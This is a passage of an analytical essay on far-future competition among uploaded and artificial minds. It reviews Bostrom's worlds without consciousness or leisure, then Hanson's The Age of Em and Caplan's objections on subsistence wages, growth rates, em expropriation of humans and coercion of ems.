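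But Bostrom saw no compelling reason to be confident that whole minds would win. Human minds may be the best design only for something made of neurons inside a skull. Engineers working with uploads could copy modules, send large amounts of information between parts of different minds, and build structures that no biological brain could contain. The best designs might then be single modules, vast colonies of them, or minds as complex as ours that work quite differently. There might be no place left for a human kind of mind. This possibility seems reasonable, but it depends on whether anyone can separate a mind into modules.

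Bostrom gave less support for the loss of consciousness. He pointed out that we usually assume corporations and nation states feel nothing themselves, even though they are highly complex and contain conscious people. We also don't think a neurosurgeon harms anyone by removing a small part of a brain to help the rest work better. So a society could contain many complex things above and below the level of a person, but no one whose welfare matters.

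The comparison with corporations is weaker than it looks because employees exchange information slowly, by talking and writing, while modules could exchange it about as quickly as the parts of a brain do. A combination of modules might therefore be more like a brain than a company. Bostrom allowed for this when he wrote that the value of these combinations may depend on exactly what they are like.

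People on an e-mail list discussed the paper soon after he finished it. Wilson quoted another member, Jeff Medina, who saw nothing to gain from removing conscious experience and said that blind people are not fitter than sighted people. Wilson replied that human subjectivity comes from poor insight into our own minds, so a perfectly rational design would get more from the same computing power. At most, this argument would show that the most efficient minds are very different from ours. Wilson admitted that he couldn't tell whether minds partway between ours and those would have subjective experience.

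### A Disneyland with no children

Bostrom returned to this world in *Superintelligence*. *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* quotes his description of a technologically brilliant society with nobody there to benefit from it, which he called "A Disneyland with no children". An amusement park is valuable because visitors enjoy it, so better rides would do no good if nobody ever came. Economic growth would likewise have no value if nobody could enjoy what the economy produced.

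In the 2004 paper, Bostrom said that it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. So an upload economy full of happy copies would not be his empty Disneyland, even if no biological humans were left.

By 2014, Bostrom's argument relied less on modules. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2017) thought the loss of consciousness was most plausible for artificial intelligence, because its structure might be very different from a human mind's. But it could also happen in an economy that began with conscious uploads. Competition might lead uploads to modify themselves repeatedly until they had little in common with their originals, or lead companies to replace them with AI written from scratch.

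Bostrom also suggested that pleasure and pain might disappear because they are not the most effective way to motivate a complex artificial agent. Such an agent might instead represent its goals explicitly and calculate how well each action served them. The empty world would then be easier to reach, because scientists would no longer have to cut minds into parts that fit together. Unconscious designs would still have to be more productive than conscious ones.

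Some readers went further than Bostrom. *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* argues that harsh competition among minds that can edit themselves and each other "necessarily" removes everything that isn't as productive as possible, including love, family and art. "Necessarily" is much stronger than anything Bostrom claimed. In the outsourcing scenario as *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) describes it, people hand all their thinking to non-conscious programs. In Bostrom's version, the modules come from uploaded minds, and it is less obvious that nothing conscious would remain.

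The Disneyland post also offers what it calls a faint hope, that an economy of tiny, mindless agents might develop large-scale patterns that copied themselves and evolved, as living things did from chemicals. Those patterns might eventually become conscious, with the economy playing the role that physics plays for us. The post's introduction calls its second half "total crackpottery", and the post gives little reason to expect such patterns. But the idea does show that Bostrom's description assumes nothing at the level of the whole economy would be conscious.

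### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's second world, workers remain conscious but do nothing worthwhile for its own sake. Bostrom thought much of the meaning in human life may come from enjoying things like humour, love, games, art, friendship, parenting and sport. People enjoy these because doing so helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a different environment, the fittest workers might be those who did only intense, repetitive work aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

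The economics is the same as in Hanson's 1994 essay, and Hanson expected uploads to give up frills too.

Bostrom's world is worse than Hanson's. Hanson expected uploads to keep any leisure that paid for itself. Bostrom supposed that perhaps no leisure would, in which case even a short holiday would be a competitive disadvantage.

The work is also different. Hanson's main example was a contract lawyer, whose work is skilled and might be interesting. Bostrom imagined work so drab that it adds nothing to the value of the worker's life. If selection removed all leisure but left people doing work they loved, the result would be much closer to Hanson's world than to Bostrom's second world. Uploads who loved contract law for its own sake would seem to be what Bostrom called eudaemonic agents, which keep consciousness and enjoy some activities for their own sake. His second world therefore requires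 that the most productive workers don't love their work, or at least that their love of it adds nothing of value.

In 2004, Bostrom called the workers' world "radically impoverished" because of what it lacked, and did not say that the workers suffered. In *Superintelligence*, he considered that they might also be miserable, so the result could be bad in itself as well as a lost opportunity. He added in a footnote that even if they were always pleased with their condition, the outcome might still be morally objectionable for other reasons.

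On the e-mail list, Sebastian Hagen questioned the objection to constant work, saying he didn't understand why love, games and the other activities Bostrom listed were relevant to the value of human life. Wilson asked what else human life consists of. He also distinguished losing the desire for leisure, which changes what a mind wants, from losing subjective experience, which changes how it works. Someone could choose constant work without becoming one of the mindless outsourcers, though competition might push the same person into both changes.

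A similar disagreement came up in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of the later book. One participant argued that poor uploads could still have luxurious surroundings. Another answered that uploads who cared about luxury would lose to those who were indifferent to it and put all their attention into their jobs. The first replied that surroundings can be luxurious without being very distracting. Virtual scenery could indeed cost very little, but an upload that stops work to admire it also loses time. Whether a taste for luxury survives depends on whether enjoying it slows work down.

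### Could play survive as a signal?

Animals and people already do many things that seem useless. The peacock's tail impresses peahens because it is a burden that only a healthy bird can bear. Biologists call this costly signalling. Dancing, joking and writing poetry may have evolved partly because they show qualities that others can't observe directly, such as health, status or resources. Our distant ancestors did these things too, so we can't explain them as a temporary result of modern wealth.

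This gives some hope for Bostrom's eudaemonic agents. If play reveals something useful about the player, selection might preserve play even if it contributes nothing else to production. Bostrom couldn't rule this out, but he gave three reasons to doubt it.

The first is that many of nature's showiest displays exist to attract mates, and uploads can reproduce by copying. This removes one major reason for display, but uploads would still have to convince clients, allies and possible enemies. Bostrom himself wrote that displays can show strength and good alliances, among other things.

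He also thought that advanced creatures might have cheaper ways to prove what they are like. A bank would rather see a borrower's accounts than her Rolex. Similarly, an auditing firm might inspect a mind directly and certify that it has the qualities it claims. The lawyer in the previous section had to spend $12,000 a year on impressive virtual offices to attract clients. If a $500 annual audit satisfied them just as well, she could give up the offices and charge $11,500 a year less. Any lawyer who kept such offices would have to enjoy them enough to pay for them herself.

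This argument is particularly strong for uploads, since their minds are already in a form that a computer can read. But it depends on an auditor being able to find the relevant quality. An auditor could easily check whether a copy had passed a legal examination, but might find it much harder to tell from a scan whether the copy would stay loyal under pressure.

Finally, a display can survive without being worth having. Bostrom quotes a 2003 working paper by Kansa on the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, where rival chiefs publicly destroyed great wealth. Gang violence can also show strength. Bostrom wonders whether future signals would be more like a nightingale's song or a toad's croak.

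Signals may also fail to preserve consciousness, because a joke can show intelligence whether or not the joker enjoys telling it. If unconscious programs can produce equally good jokes at lower cost, selection might replace every mind that finds jokes funny with such programs.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom applied the idea to happiness. He suggested that cheerfulness may have spread because it made people look healthy, secure and popular, which would leave humans happier than the most efficient workers need to be. If so, some of that happiness could disappear once looking cheerful was no longer an advantage.

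### Two senses of being outcompeted

Both worlds assume that eudaemonic agents lose to less playful or less conscious competitors. Bostrom pointed out that losing can mean two different things.

They might lose their resources to more efficient agents and eventually become extinct, as usually happens when one species outcompetes another. Or they might keep their numbers and property indefinitely while everyone else multiplied, so that their share of the world's population and wealth kept shrinking. The leisured lineage in the earlier illustration was outcompeted only in this second sense.

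Bostrom doubted that eudaemonic agents could keep their property forever. But he thought the outcome would be a disaster even if they did, because their competitors would take resources that could have supported better lives. He compared the competitors to a ravaging fire that consumes space, sunlight and matter. Hanson's colonisation paper, which Bostrom cites in a note to this passage, uses the similar image of a wildfire. He wrote there that strict property rights might protect what eudaemonic agents already owned, and that they might claim some new territory, but that more efficient colonists would eventually be the first to reach whatever was left.

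If eudaemonic agents kept our solar system and efficient, joyless colonists took the rest of the galaxy, nobody would have stolen anything from the eudaemonic agents, and they might live very well. But they would have only one of the galaxy's more than a hundred billion stars. Bostrom counted the good lives that could have existed around the other stars as a tremendous loss.

Bostrom wanted eudaemonic agents to have as many resources as possible in total, so on his view a fall in their share isn't always bad. He said that unconscious robots with property of their own could help if they made the economy large enough. If the eudaemonic agents' share of the world's resources fell from all to a tenth while the total grew 20-fold, they would have twice as much as before. The disaster occurs when they end up with much less than they would have had without the competition.

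Calling this a disaster also requires two judgements about value. The first is that failing to create good lives is a serious loss. Someone who cares only about people who already exist might see little wrong with the second kind of defeat, since the people it leaves behind can go on living well. The second is that the competitors' own lives are worth little or nothing. Bostrom assumes this in his description of the two worlds. Hanson's winners, however, were people who accepted hard work and low pay. If their lives are worth living, a galaxy full of them is not a lost opportunity on the same scale. This is why Hanson could advise reluctant readers to get used to leaving a rich but marginalised lineage, while Bostrom treated a similar outcome as a catastrophe.

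### Could eudaemonic agents protect themselves?

Bostrom gave three reasons why a free market might not be enough to keep love and art alive. One might expect it to be enough, since people who value these things would spend their own money on them, and nobody thinks we must tax investment today to keep people enjoying themselves.

First, property rights might fail. More efficient agents could take over by force, or influence governments to pass laws in their favour. In *Superintelligence 18*, one participant proposed treating each copy lineage as a single citizen with a guaranteed income and protected independence. Another objected that less efficient lineages would have to defend themselves indefinitely against military, political and computer attacks. If a single power could enforce the law well enough to prevent these attacks, the world would already have something like a singleton.

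Second, eudaemonic agents might change. If 1 percent of them lost their taste for play in each generation and no agents gained it, about 37 percent would be left after 100 generations and less than 1 percent after 500. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a small loss in each generation is enough to eliminate almost all of them.

Third, people may want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future but leave it to others to pay for them, which economists call the free-rider problem. If a million people share this wish, each knows that their own contribution will hardly matter, so they all spend their money on something else.

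Bostrom also considered whether eudaemonic agents could stop dangerous competitors from arising. Uploads could check every copy against its original before running it, which would almost eliminate random errors. They might also make what he called safety pacts. Before an upload modified its own mind, it could appoint a trusted copy to watch the process and reverse the change if the original would not have approved of the result.

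These measures could not catch every change in what a mind wants. New combinations of modules, new abilities and ordinary learning might all cause changes that nobody could predict. Preventing all of them might require a static society with no experimentation, which Bostrom thought undesirable in itself.

Even perfect copying would fail if the first uploads already included people who preferred work to everything else. Bostrom thought it safe to assume that some people living now would make many copies of themselves and happily give up leisure to do so. Hagen, for example, wrote that turning himself into an all-work mind might be among the first things he did after uploading.

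Bostrom thought eudaemonic agents would not necessarily be defeated even if agents went to war over resources. The two sides, he thought, would probably not divide neatly into eudaemonic agents and everyone else. Advanced minds might be able to scan one another and commit permanently to an alliance. Some eudaemonic agents could then join the winning side on good terms, and their allies could not later turn on them. This route to safety would involve losses and risks, but plants and animals that lose an evolutionary contest have no such option.

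Bostrom thought that if one of these worlds were the default, only a singleton could prevent it. The singleton could ban outsourcing, but this would sacrifice efficiency because outsourcing is often the most efficient way to get things done. He preferred to tax outsourcing, subsidise eudaemonic minds and ban the most dangerous kinds of agent. In the earlier illustration, a tax of one-tenth on the frugal lineage's return would cut its growth from 10 percent to 9 percent, and the leisured lineage would stop losing ground. A single country could do the same within its borders, but its economy would grow more slowly than its rivals' and they would eventually overtake it. The kind of strong local defence that Dai described might save such a country from conquest, but it would not stop its rivals from taking most of the unclaimed stars. Bostrom suggested that a singleton could control distant colonies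 by giving the first colonists a basic desire to obey its laws, including a law that they pass this desire on to their descendants. He warned that creating a singleton might also increase some risks, including that of a permanent, oppressive world regime.

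## The world described in The Age of Em

Hanson returned to uploads in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), where he called them ems, short for emulations. The book starts with the physics of an upload economy, then covers its labour market, organisations and social life. It includes details such as the pipes that would cool em cities and the swear words ems might use.

### Predicting a world with nobody in charge

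Hanson assumed that cheap ems exist and then applied standard results from one academic field after another. In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, he said he took the easy predictions from each field and moved on when the questions got hard. He assumed many buyers and sellers, little regulation and nobody in charge, as supply and demand analysis usually does. He also skipped the transition and described ems who had already got used to their world. He was trying to predict what would happen if people did the least to avoid it, and told his audience they didn't have to like it.

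Hanson treated ems as black boxes. Engineers can switch an em on or off, copy it, erase it or change its speed, but they don't know how to edit a mind or join parts of two minds together. This assumption rules out Bostrom's mindless outsourcers. In an earlier talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) said that people would probably learn to take minds apart eventually, "but not yet". So the book describes a period before Bostrom's first world could begin, and gives no reason to think that world won't follow.

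Like the 1994 essay, the book assumes that ems arrive before human-level AI. Hanson had asked veteran AI researchers how far their fields had moved toward human abilities in 20 years, and they typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way. At that pace, reaching human level would take two to four centuries. His predictions about ems depend on this order of events, which now looks doubtful because AI has improved much faster since then.

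Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), quotes Hanson's estimate of his accuracy. Hanson expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30 percent of future situations if his main assumptions held, and in at least 10 percent without that condition. Alexander found it odd that the book was so detailed when these numbers were so modest. He also thought it dangerous to assume that competition would lead ems to the best institutions, which in the book include prediction markets, Hanson's invention. He compared this assumption with a forecast from 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. Competition should change the cost of a worker much more quickly than a society's customs, so the predictions about wages deserve more trust than those about customs such as religion.

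### Clans of elite workers

Wages fall in the book for the same reason as in 1994. When a reader on Econlib asked what the ems would produce, Hanson answered that they would mostly produce the hardware, energy and other things that keep ems running. Subsistence farmers likewise spent most of their time on food, clothing and shelter.

An employer who can hire any number of copies of the best worker has little reason to hire the second best. Most ems would therefore descend from very few people. Hanson put the number at about 300 in his 2012 talk, at a few hundred in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), and at a thousand in the book. If a trillion ems came from a thousand people, each person would have a billion copies on average. The people copied would be as exceptional as Nobel Prize winners and Olympic gold medallists, and devoted to their work. Hanson also expected most of them to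 be religious, because religious people tend to be more productive today.

The book calls a copy lineage a clan, and members trust their clan more than people now trust their families. The clan is legally liable for what its members do, so it has a reason to police them, and lenders have less to fear if a copy defaults. A clan can also tell a member how similar careers and marriages turned out for other copies.

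Clans would guard their minds closely, because a thief with a stolen copy could compete with them in their own trade. Some ems might instead let anyone who paid for the hardware copy them. Other workers could then charge extra only for being better than these "open source" ems, which would help keep wages low.

Caplan thought Hanson had misjudged who would be copied most. In his Econlib review, he asked why investors wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, who want little personal life and never complain. If they did, most of the book's social detail would be wrong. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that people have varied greatly in how hard they work and how readily they obey, and that we still understand past workers by analogy with ourselves.

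At Hanson's suggestion, Caplan tested five random pages from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and concluded in Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions* that Hanson was "only 80% wrong". Hanson used the same comments to count 63 percent wrong in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, and said half of those errors came from Caplan's assumption that ems would be literally robot-like. Five pages are too few to settle much, but they show how heavily the social chapters depend on the personalities of a few hundred people. Hanson pointed out in Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan* that low wages, fast growth and some other results don't depend on those personalities. That seems right, since obedient and difficult ems need the same hardware.

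### A thousand times human speed

The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. An em running at a thousand times human speed costs a thousand times as much per hour as one running at human speed, but it also does a thousand times as much work, so each task costs about the same. In the book, ems run at speeds from a million times slower than humans to a million times faster. Hanson guesses that the typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human.

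Hanson expected ems to crowd into a few huge cities and leave most of the Earth to humans, partly because of the speed of light. Most ems work at virtual desks and meet in virtual rooms, and a meeting feels natural only if signals travel fast enough that nobody notices the delay. Humans can meet this way from opposite sides of the Earth. At 16 times human speed the limit is about 1,000 kilometres, and at 16 million times it is a metre. By the same proportion, the limit for the typical em is about 16 kilometres, or the width of a large city. Ems can also crowd together without most traffic jams, since they can attend a meeting without going anywhere.

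The other pressure comes from careers. Hanson thought minds, like old software, become harder to adapt as they gain experience, and that an em would be useful for about a century of its own time. If the economy doubles every month, an em running at human speed would see it double 1,200 times during its career, and its training would be out of date almost at once. At a thousand times human speed, a month lasts about 83 years, so the economy doubles only about once in a career. The typical em would therefore experience a more stable world than we do.

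Fast ems would make large firms easier to run. In Hanson's example, a firm has 341 employees, with one boss for every four people at each level. A single em running 21 times faster than the others could replace the 21 bosses at the top, and would not need meetings to find out what the other 20 were doing. Ems who work with physical objects would need bodies that match their speed, because a faster mind can control quicker and smaller limbs. An em running at a thousand times human speed would have a body about two millimetres tall.

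Speed would also divide ems into classes. They would tend to choose the same speeds as their colleagues and friends, and the faster classes would be richer and have higher status. One vote per em would make little sense when some live a million times faster than others, so Hanson suggested weighting votes by speed.

### Copies that last an afternoon

Most ems at any moment would be what Hanson called spurs, copies that an em makes for a single task. The task usually lasts a few hours, and the spur then ends or retires. Spurs are cheap because they start work rested and stop before they need to sleep. Hanson cited research suggesting that mental performance falls by about 0.1 percent per minute of work and recovers by 1 percent per minute of rest. At those rates, workers need about a tenth of the working day for breaks and shouldn't go much longer than an hour or two without one. He concluded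 that many tasks, and many spurs, would last about an hour.

Hanson's best example is a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the past 20 years. Each morning a thousand copies of him start work, and each does one two-hour job. One copy then has the rest of the day off, and the others end. If the remaining copy is awake for 16 hours, the copies together have worked 2,000 hours and had 14 hours of leisure. Work takes up more than 99 percent of their waking time, but the plumber who wakes the next morning remembers mostly leisure. Hanson accepted that this memory is misleading, and said the plumber would know the truth if anyone asked him.

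Most ems would work hard for at least half of their waking hours. As a precedent, Hanson noted that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. Assuming eight hours of sleep a night, that is 61 to 67 percent of waking time.

A spur who regarded its end as death would work poorly or never agree to start. Most copies end even when the work goes well, so ordinary employment requires the attitude Hanson described in 1994, which treats losing a copy like forgetting a party. Hanson claimed only that competition would select for this attitude, not that it was philosophically correct.

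Forgetting would still cause trouble between people. An em who told a colleague something important would be annoyed if the colleague who heard it no longer existed the next day. Firms could avoid this by copying whole teams, who would work, socialise and then end or retire together. Forgetting would also be useful in some cases. If a president wanted to start a war but couldn't reveal the reason, the president and a citizen could each send a copy into a sealed safe, where the president's copy would explain everything. The citizen's copy would then send out a single yes or no, and neither copy would leave.

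An em could speed up for some of its remaining leisure, taking a whole day off and returning to work two minutes later. This would save the employer time, but the em would still have to pay for a full day of computing. Alexander described a cheaper method, in which an employer gives one em a holiday, saves a copy of the refreshed mind and starts every later worker from that copy. Beautiful virtual surroundings would cost very little. Hanson thought they would help make ems' lives pleasant, but Caplan disagreed.

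### Slow retirement

An em that is no longer worth employing can retire by slowing down. At 1 percent of its working speed, it costs 1 percent as much to run. In Alexander's example, a year at normal speed costs $100 and an em has saved $10. If the savings earn 1 percent a year, the 10 cents of interest pays for a thousandth of normal speed indefinitely, and the em would experience about one week every 20 years.

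Slowing down makes retirement affordable, but it also makes the outside world more dangerous, since more can go wrong in each day the em experiences. Hanson thought the em era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it. In that time, a typical em that slowed to human speed would experience a year or two of retirement, and one that slowed to a thousandth of human speed would experience less than 18 hours. Whether retirement lasts longer depends on what comes next, which Hanson said he couldn't predict.

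### Could the economy double every month?

In the book, Hanson assumes that the em economy doubles every month, while output in the main example of his 1998 growth model doubled every 18 months. For that example, he assumed that computers would keep improving at a fixed pace. In his 2012 talk, he suggested that the pace might depend on how many computers people make and use, in which case a faster economy would also improve its computers faster.

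The book gives two further arguments, which Caplan quoted in his review. The first concerns machines that copy themselves. Special 3D printers could already make about half of their own parts in three days. A printer could reproduce in about a week if the other half took equally long, or in about five weeks if it took ten times longer. Hanson concluded that existing manufacturing methods could copy themselves in a few weeks to a few months.

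His second argument was historical. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people were foragers, every 1,000 years when they were farmers, and every 15 years in the industrial era, so growth sped up about 250-fold in the first jump and 67-fold in the second. Hanson says in the book that another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between one week and one month, but these rounded figures give about three to twelve weeks. He called this a weak clue, and two earlier jumps are very little evidence for the size of a third.

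Caplan called the monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". A printer needs a site, a permit, raw materials and electricity, and any of these could hold up the next printer. Zoning rules alone might be enough to delay it. If ems were bad at even one essential task, they would also have to wait for humans to do it. Caplan said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate.

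Hanson answered that one could have used the same argument to rule out farming or industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, he argued, but people eventually overcame them, and would have a strong reason to do so again if fast growth let one city or nation dominate the world. Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that doubling every month requires overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because faster change runs into more obstacles. He put the chance of such growth at one in a million even if ems existed, and predicted that at least 95 percent of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him.

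Common sense is a weak basis for that much confidence, but the earlier jumps show only that growth can speed up greatly, not that it can reach this rate. Hanson came close to conceding this in 2012, when he said that the speed of change people can handle limits how fast an economy can grow, and that he would have to predict slower growth if ems couldn't adapt quickly enough.

Later work on robot factories supports a figure between the two men's. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks, but only after major advances such as nanotechnology. With today's physical technology and plenty of AI to direct it, it puts the doubling time for robots at around a year. Construction could slow this growth, because even if ems planned a factory very quickly, concrete would take as long to set as it does now. Epoch AI's *How fast could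 robot production scale up* reports that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries.

A yearly doubling would still be 15 times as fast as today's growth, and wages would still fall to subsistence if copies could multiply faster than the economy. But an em would need to run at only about a hundred times human speed for the economy to double once in its career, so ems could spread out over a much larger area.

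### The retired humans

Biological humans lose their jobs almost all at once, since ems do the same work for less. But humans start out owning nearly everything. If the economy doubled every month, $1,000 in investments that kept pace would grow to about $4 million in a year. Hanson said in the book that people with no assets, charity or government help would probably starve. He repeated his advice to acquire assets early, and warned that the change could take as little as five years once it began. Governments could also redistribute money from rich humans to poor ones with less harm than today, since taxes can't discourage retired people from working.

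Hanson expected humans to grow richer but end up with only a small share of total wealth, because they would choose worse investments than ems and spend more of the returns. Caplan thought humans would keep everything, because ems would own nothing. He also complained that the book hardly discusses these suddenly rich people, estimating on Econlib (2016) that about 2 percent of it is about them. Hanson replied that very little happens to humans during the em era, which lasts only a year or two in human time.

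Humans' comfort depends on ems respecting their property. Hanson compared humans in this world to today's retirees, whom workers could rob but don't. Workers hold back partly because they have ties to retirees, and partly because robbery on that scale would threaten the laws and banks that everyone relies on. Ems expect to retire too, and would be just as easy to rob. Hanson called it "a reasonable hope" that humans would be safe for the same reasons.

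Caplan's objection was that ems would have a very long time to change their minds. Suppose each generation of ems has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing what humans own. If a hundred generations pass in one human year, the chance that one of them does it is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%,

or roughly the 40 percent that Caplan gave. A hundred generations is probably too many. A typical em lives through a thousand years in one human year, which is about 33 generations of 30 years, and the risk is then 15 percent. Over two years it is about 28 percent, which is still far too high for anyone's life savings.

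The calculation also assumes that the risk never changes. It might fall, because humans' share of the wealth would shrink, leaving less to gain by taking it. Or it might rise, because Hanson relied partly on social ties between ems and humans, and few ems would feel close to people their clan had last spoken to centuries ago.

Hanson didn't dispute the arithmetic. He said Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he could, and that a reasonable hope is quite different from telling people not to worry. Caplan answered that he wasn't asking for a guarantee, and asked what was wrong with an argument that humans would probably be wiped out within a year or so. Caplan himself didn't expect this, because he thought investors would choose ems too docile to rebel. Hanson couldn't use that defence, since his ems are ambitious people with human personalities.

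### What changed from 1994

The Age of Em keeps the main economic ideas of the 1994 essay almost unchanged. Copying still drives wages to subsistence, copies of a few originals still fill most jobs, and ordinary people still need to own something before wages fall. The speeds are not very different either, since the uploads in one of the essay's examples ran about 260 times as fast as humans.

Hanson changed his mind more about how far selection would go, or at least about how much of it to describe. In the essay, he followed selection over the long run, until uploads gave up every frill and lost the wish for children, and he considered investors who altered minds with drugs or torture. In the book, selection is mostly among people already alive. Ems stay near the range of human personalities because the era is short and nobody can edit them.

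Even a short era allows some of the older kind of selection. If the frugal lineage from the earlier illustration doubled its wealth every month for two years, the leisured lineage's share of their combined wealth would fall from half to about 16 percent.

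## Are lives at subsistence good? Hanson's claim and his critics

Hanson did not think living at subsistence would make an em's life bad. A reader in an online discussion pressed him to compare the em world with life today. He answered that the em world would add trillions of ems with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, and wrote that this "sounds good to me".

### What poverty would be like for an em

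Most poor people in history have suffered hunger, illness and exhaustion. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson says that ems need not suffer any of these, or pain, grime, hard labour or sudden unexpected death. A virtual body gets hungry only if someone programs it to. An em that runs short of money loses computing time and slows down or stops, but humans never evolved a painful craving for computing time.

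In the same passage, Hanson expects automation to leave ems with jobs that are at least modestly challenging. They could also have excellent entertainment and a comfortable retirement once they could no longer compete. The entertainment is plausible even at subsistence. If a trillion ems watch a film that costs $100 million to make, each viewer's share is a hundredth of a cent, and the main expense is the computing time spent watching it.

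Hanson also thought poverty would carry less shame for ems than it does for people in a rich society, where being poor means having low status, because most ems would be poor. But faster ems would be richer and more respected, so the shame would be small only if ems compared themselves mainly with others of their own speed.

In *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson denied that having a low wage is like being a slave. Another participant asked what the difference was, since poor people can rarely travel and must often do work they hate. Hanson replied that most poor people in history were not employees. This answer applies better to peasants than to ems, because a peasant with land could feed himself without an employer, while an em that owns no hardware has to keep paying for the hardware that runs it.

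Someone else in that discussion pointed out that escaping hunger and cold can improve a life only so much. A life can be free of every evil on Hanson's list and still have little good in it. An em spends most of its waking life working, so whether its life is good depends largely on whether it likes its work.

### How happy are poor people?

Hanson reminds readers in his book that near-subsistence wages have been normal. Almost every animal lived on the equivalent, as did almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, and a billion people still do. Caplan replied on Econlib that hearing this would make a middle-class parent feel worse if their child was going to earn a subsistence wage.

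The history helps Hanson's case only if most of those lives were worth living. He defended that view in his blog post *Poor Folks Do Smile*, and surveys of people alive now give it some support. Bostrom cites worldwide surveys in which most people call themselves "quite happy" or "very happy", with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. When researchers asked how often people felt various good and bad moods, the balance was about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. A country's income per head had only a modest positive effect on happiness.

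But poor people do think poverty matters. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) uses survey data to show that those who live on very little do not share the romantic view some richer people have of such a life. Both findings can be true, because someone can smile often and still badly want to be less poor.

Ems might also find poverty harder at first than people who grew up with it do. *Things Probably Matter* (2016) suggests that people judge their happiness against the life they regard as normal. Germans in the ruins of Berlin in 1948 remembered life before the war and reported less happiness than in normal times. The first ems would remember being human, and most would be copies of outstandingly successful people. But, as the essay notes, Chinese people who grew up in poverty didn't become much happier as their country grew rich. If people do adjust to their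 surroundings, ems probably would too, after some years of subjective time.

Some human communities have chosen large families and accepted low incomes as a result. One is Kiryas Joel, a village of Satmar Hasidic Jews in New York State, where the very high birth rate helps explain why many households are poor. This resembles Hanson's picture of uploads who prefer many poorer copies to one rich one. But a poor family in New York lives far above subsistence, so even if the villagers are happy, we can learn little from them about life at subsistence.

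The anthropologist Colin Turnbull described something much closer to the limit among the Ik of northern Uganda. During a famine, he saw people forage alone, take food from children and let relatives starve. Other researchers have disputed his account, and it isn't clear how much of this behavior was normal for the Ik. In any case, the cause was hunger, which ems need not feel.

Nobody surveyed medieval peasants about their moods. Surveys of adults also leave out everyone who died young, a large share of the people born through most of history. This would be less of a problem for ems, since they start life as adults. But survey answers don't establish the point at which a life becomes better than no life at all. Someone who chooses 2 on a scale from 1 to 4 could be on either side of it.

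### Forecaster or advocate?

Hanson answered the remark about the middle-class parent by saying that "worth remembering" does not mean "don't worry". "It isn't my job to make readers like the age of em", he wrote in an exchange that Caplan reprinted on Econlib. Caplan called this a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a safer one when challenged. He said Hanson routinely portrayed the em world favourably, protested when his arguments failed to convince that he was only describing it, and resumed his advocacy a few days later.

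Caplan is right that Hanson did more than forecast. Hanson wrote on the book's website that to most ems "it seems good to be an em". But he also acknowledged the limits of his case. *Superintelligence 18* quotes him comparing people who reject the em world with parents considering disowning a child. He advised them to first find out what the child enjoys about its life and what it would criticise in theirs. If they still wanted to disown their descendants after that, he could not confidently say they were wrong.

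### Would owners rule by fear?

Caplan accepted that ems could live without pain but asked on Econlib why their owners would let them. An owner could threaten ems with hunger, sickness and everything else on Hanson's list, and carry out enough of the threats to make them believable. Hanson had considered this in the book and argued that employers now hardly ever use pain, which suggests that it does little good in advanced industrial jobs. Caplan replied that employers don't use pain because their workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit and feared execution if they failed, built the bomb.

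In the Econlib exchange, Hanson replied that he had been careful not to claim that ems wouldn't be slaves, only that we have no good reason to expect most of them to be. Most people in history weren't slaves, even where competition was strong, and slaves whose owners tortured them have not been known for good work. Research on motivation finds threats of pain useful only for the most routine physical labour. Hanson thought the best guide to ems was the few hundred most productive people in the world today, and he doubted that torture would make those people more productive.

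Caplan believed it, provided they couldn't leave. The research Hanson relied on studied workers who were free to quit. Caplan agreed that Soviet and Nazi slave labour was usually unproductive, but said this was because the camps existed mainly to crush people the regimes hated.

His most interesting argument is that an owner of identical copies could set quotas that seldom require punishment. A slave owner who doesn't know what each slave can do has to guess at a quota, and if he guesses too high, he punishes people who were doing their best. If he threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output, he would have to kill 90 percent of his workers. The owner of a thousand identical copies knows almost exactly what each can do, because the others have done the same job, so he could set the quota slightly below that.

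Good information would also make rewards more accurate, but a reward such as an hour off costs the owner an hour of computing, while a threat that is never carried out costs nothing. So Caplan seems right that copying makes fear cheaper to use. Whether fear improves skilled work is less clear. The Soviet bomb shows that first-rate science is possible under terror, but the programme also had stolen American designs and rewarded its leading scientists generously. The threat of death would do little to frighten ems who regard losing a copy as something like forgetting a party, so an owner would have to rely on pain.

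Whether owners use pain then depends largely on whether ems can quit. If an em can refuse a job, change employers or shut itself down, an owner who uses pain will lose workers. Shutting down is an escape only if the owner can't restart the em from a backup, so the law would have to cover backups too. An owner with complete control of a mind could torture it in a rich economy as easily as in a poor one. Subsistence wages make this worse mainly by leaving ems too poor to pay for a lawyer or move to another employer's hardware.

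### The docile workaholic

Caplan thought investors would choose docile workaholics to copy, so he didn't expect ems to need much frightening. His argument about fear therefore applies to the ems Hanson described rather than the ones Caplan expected.

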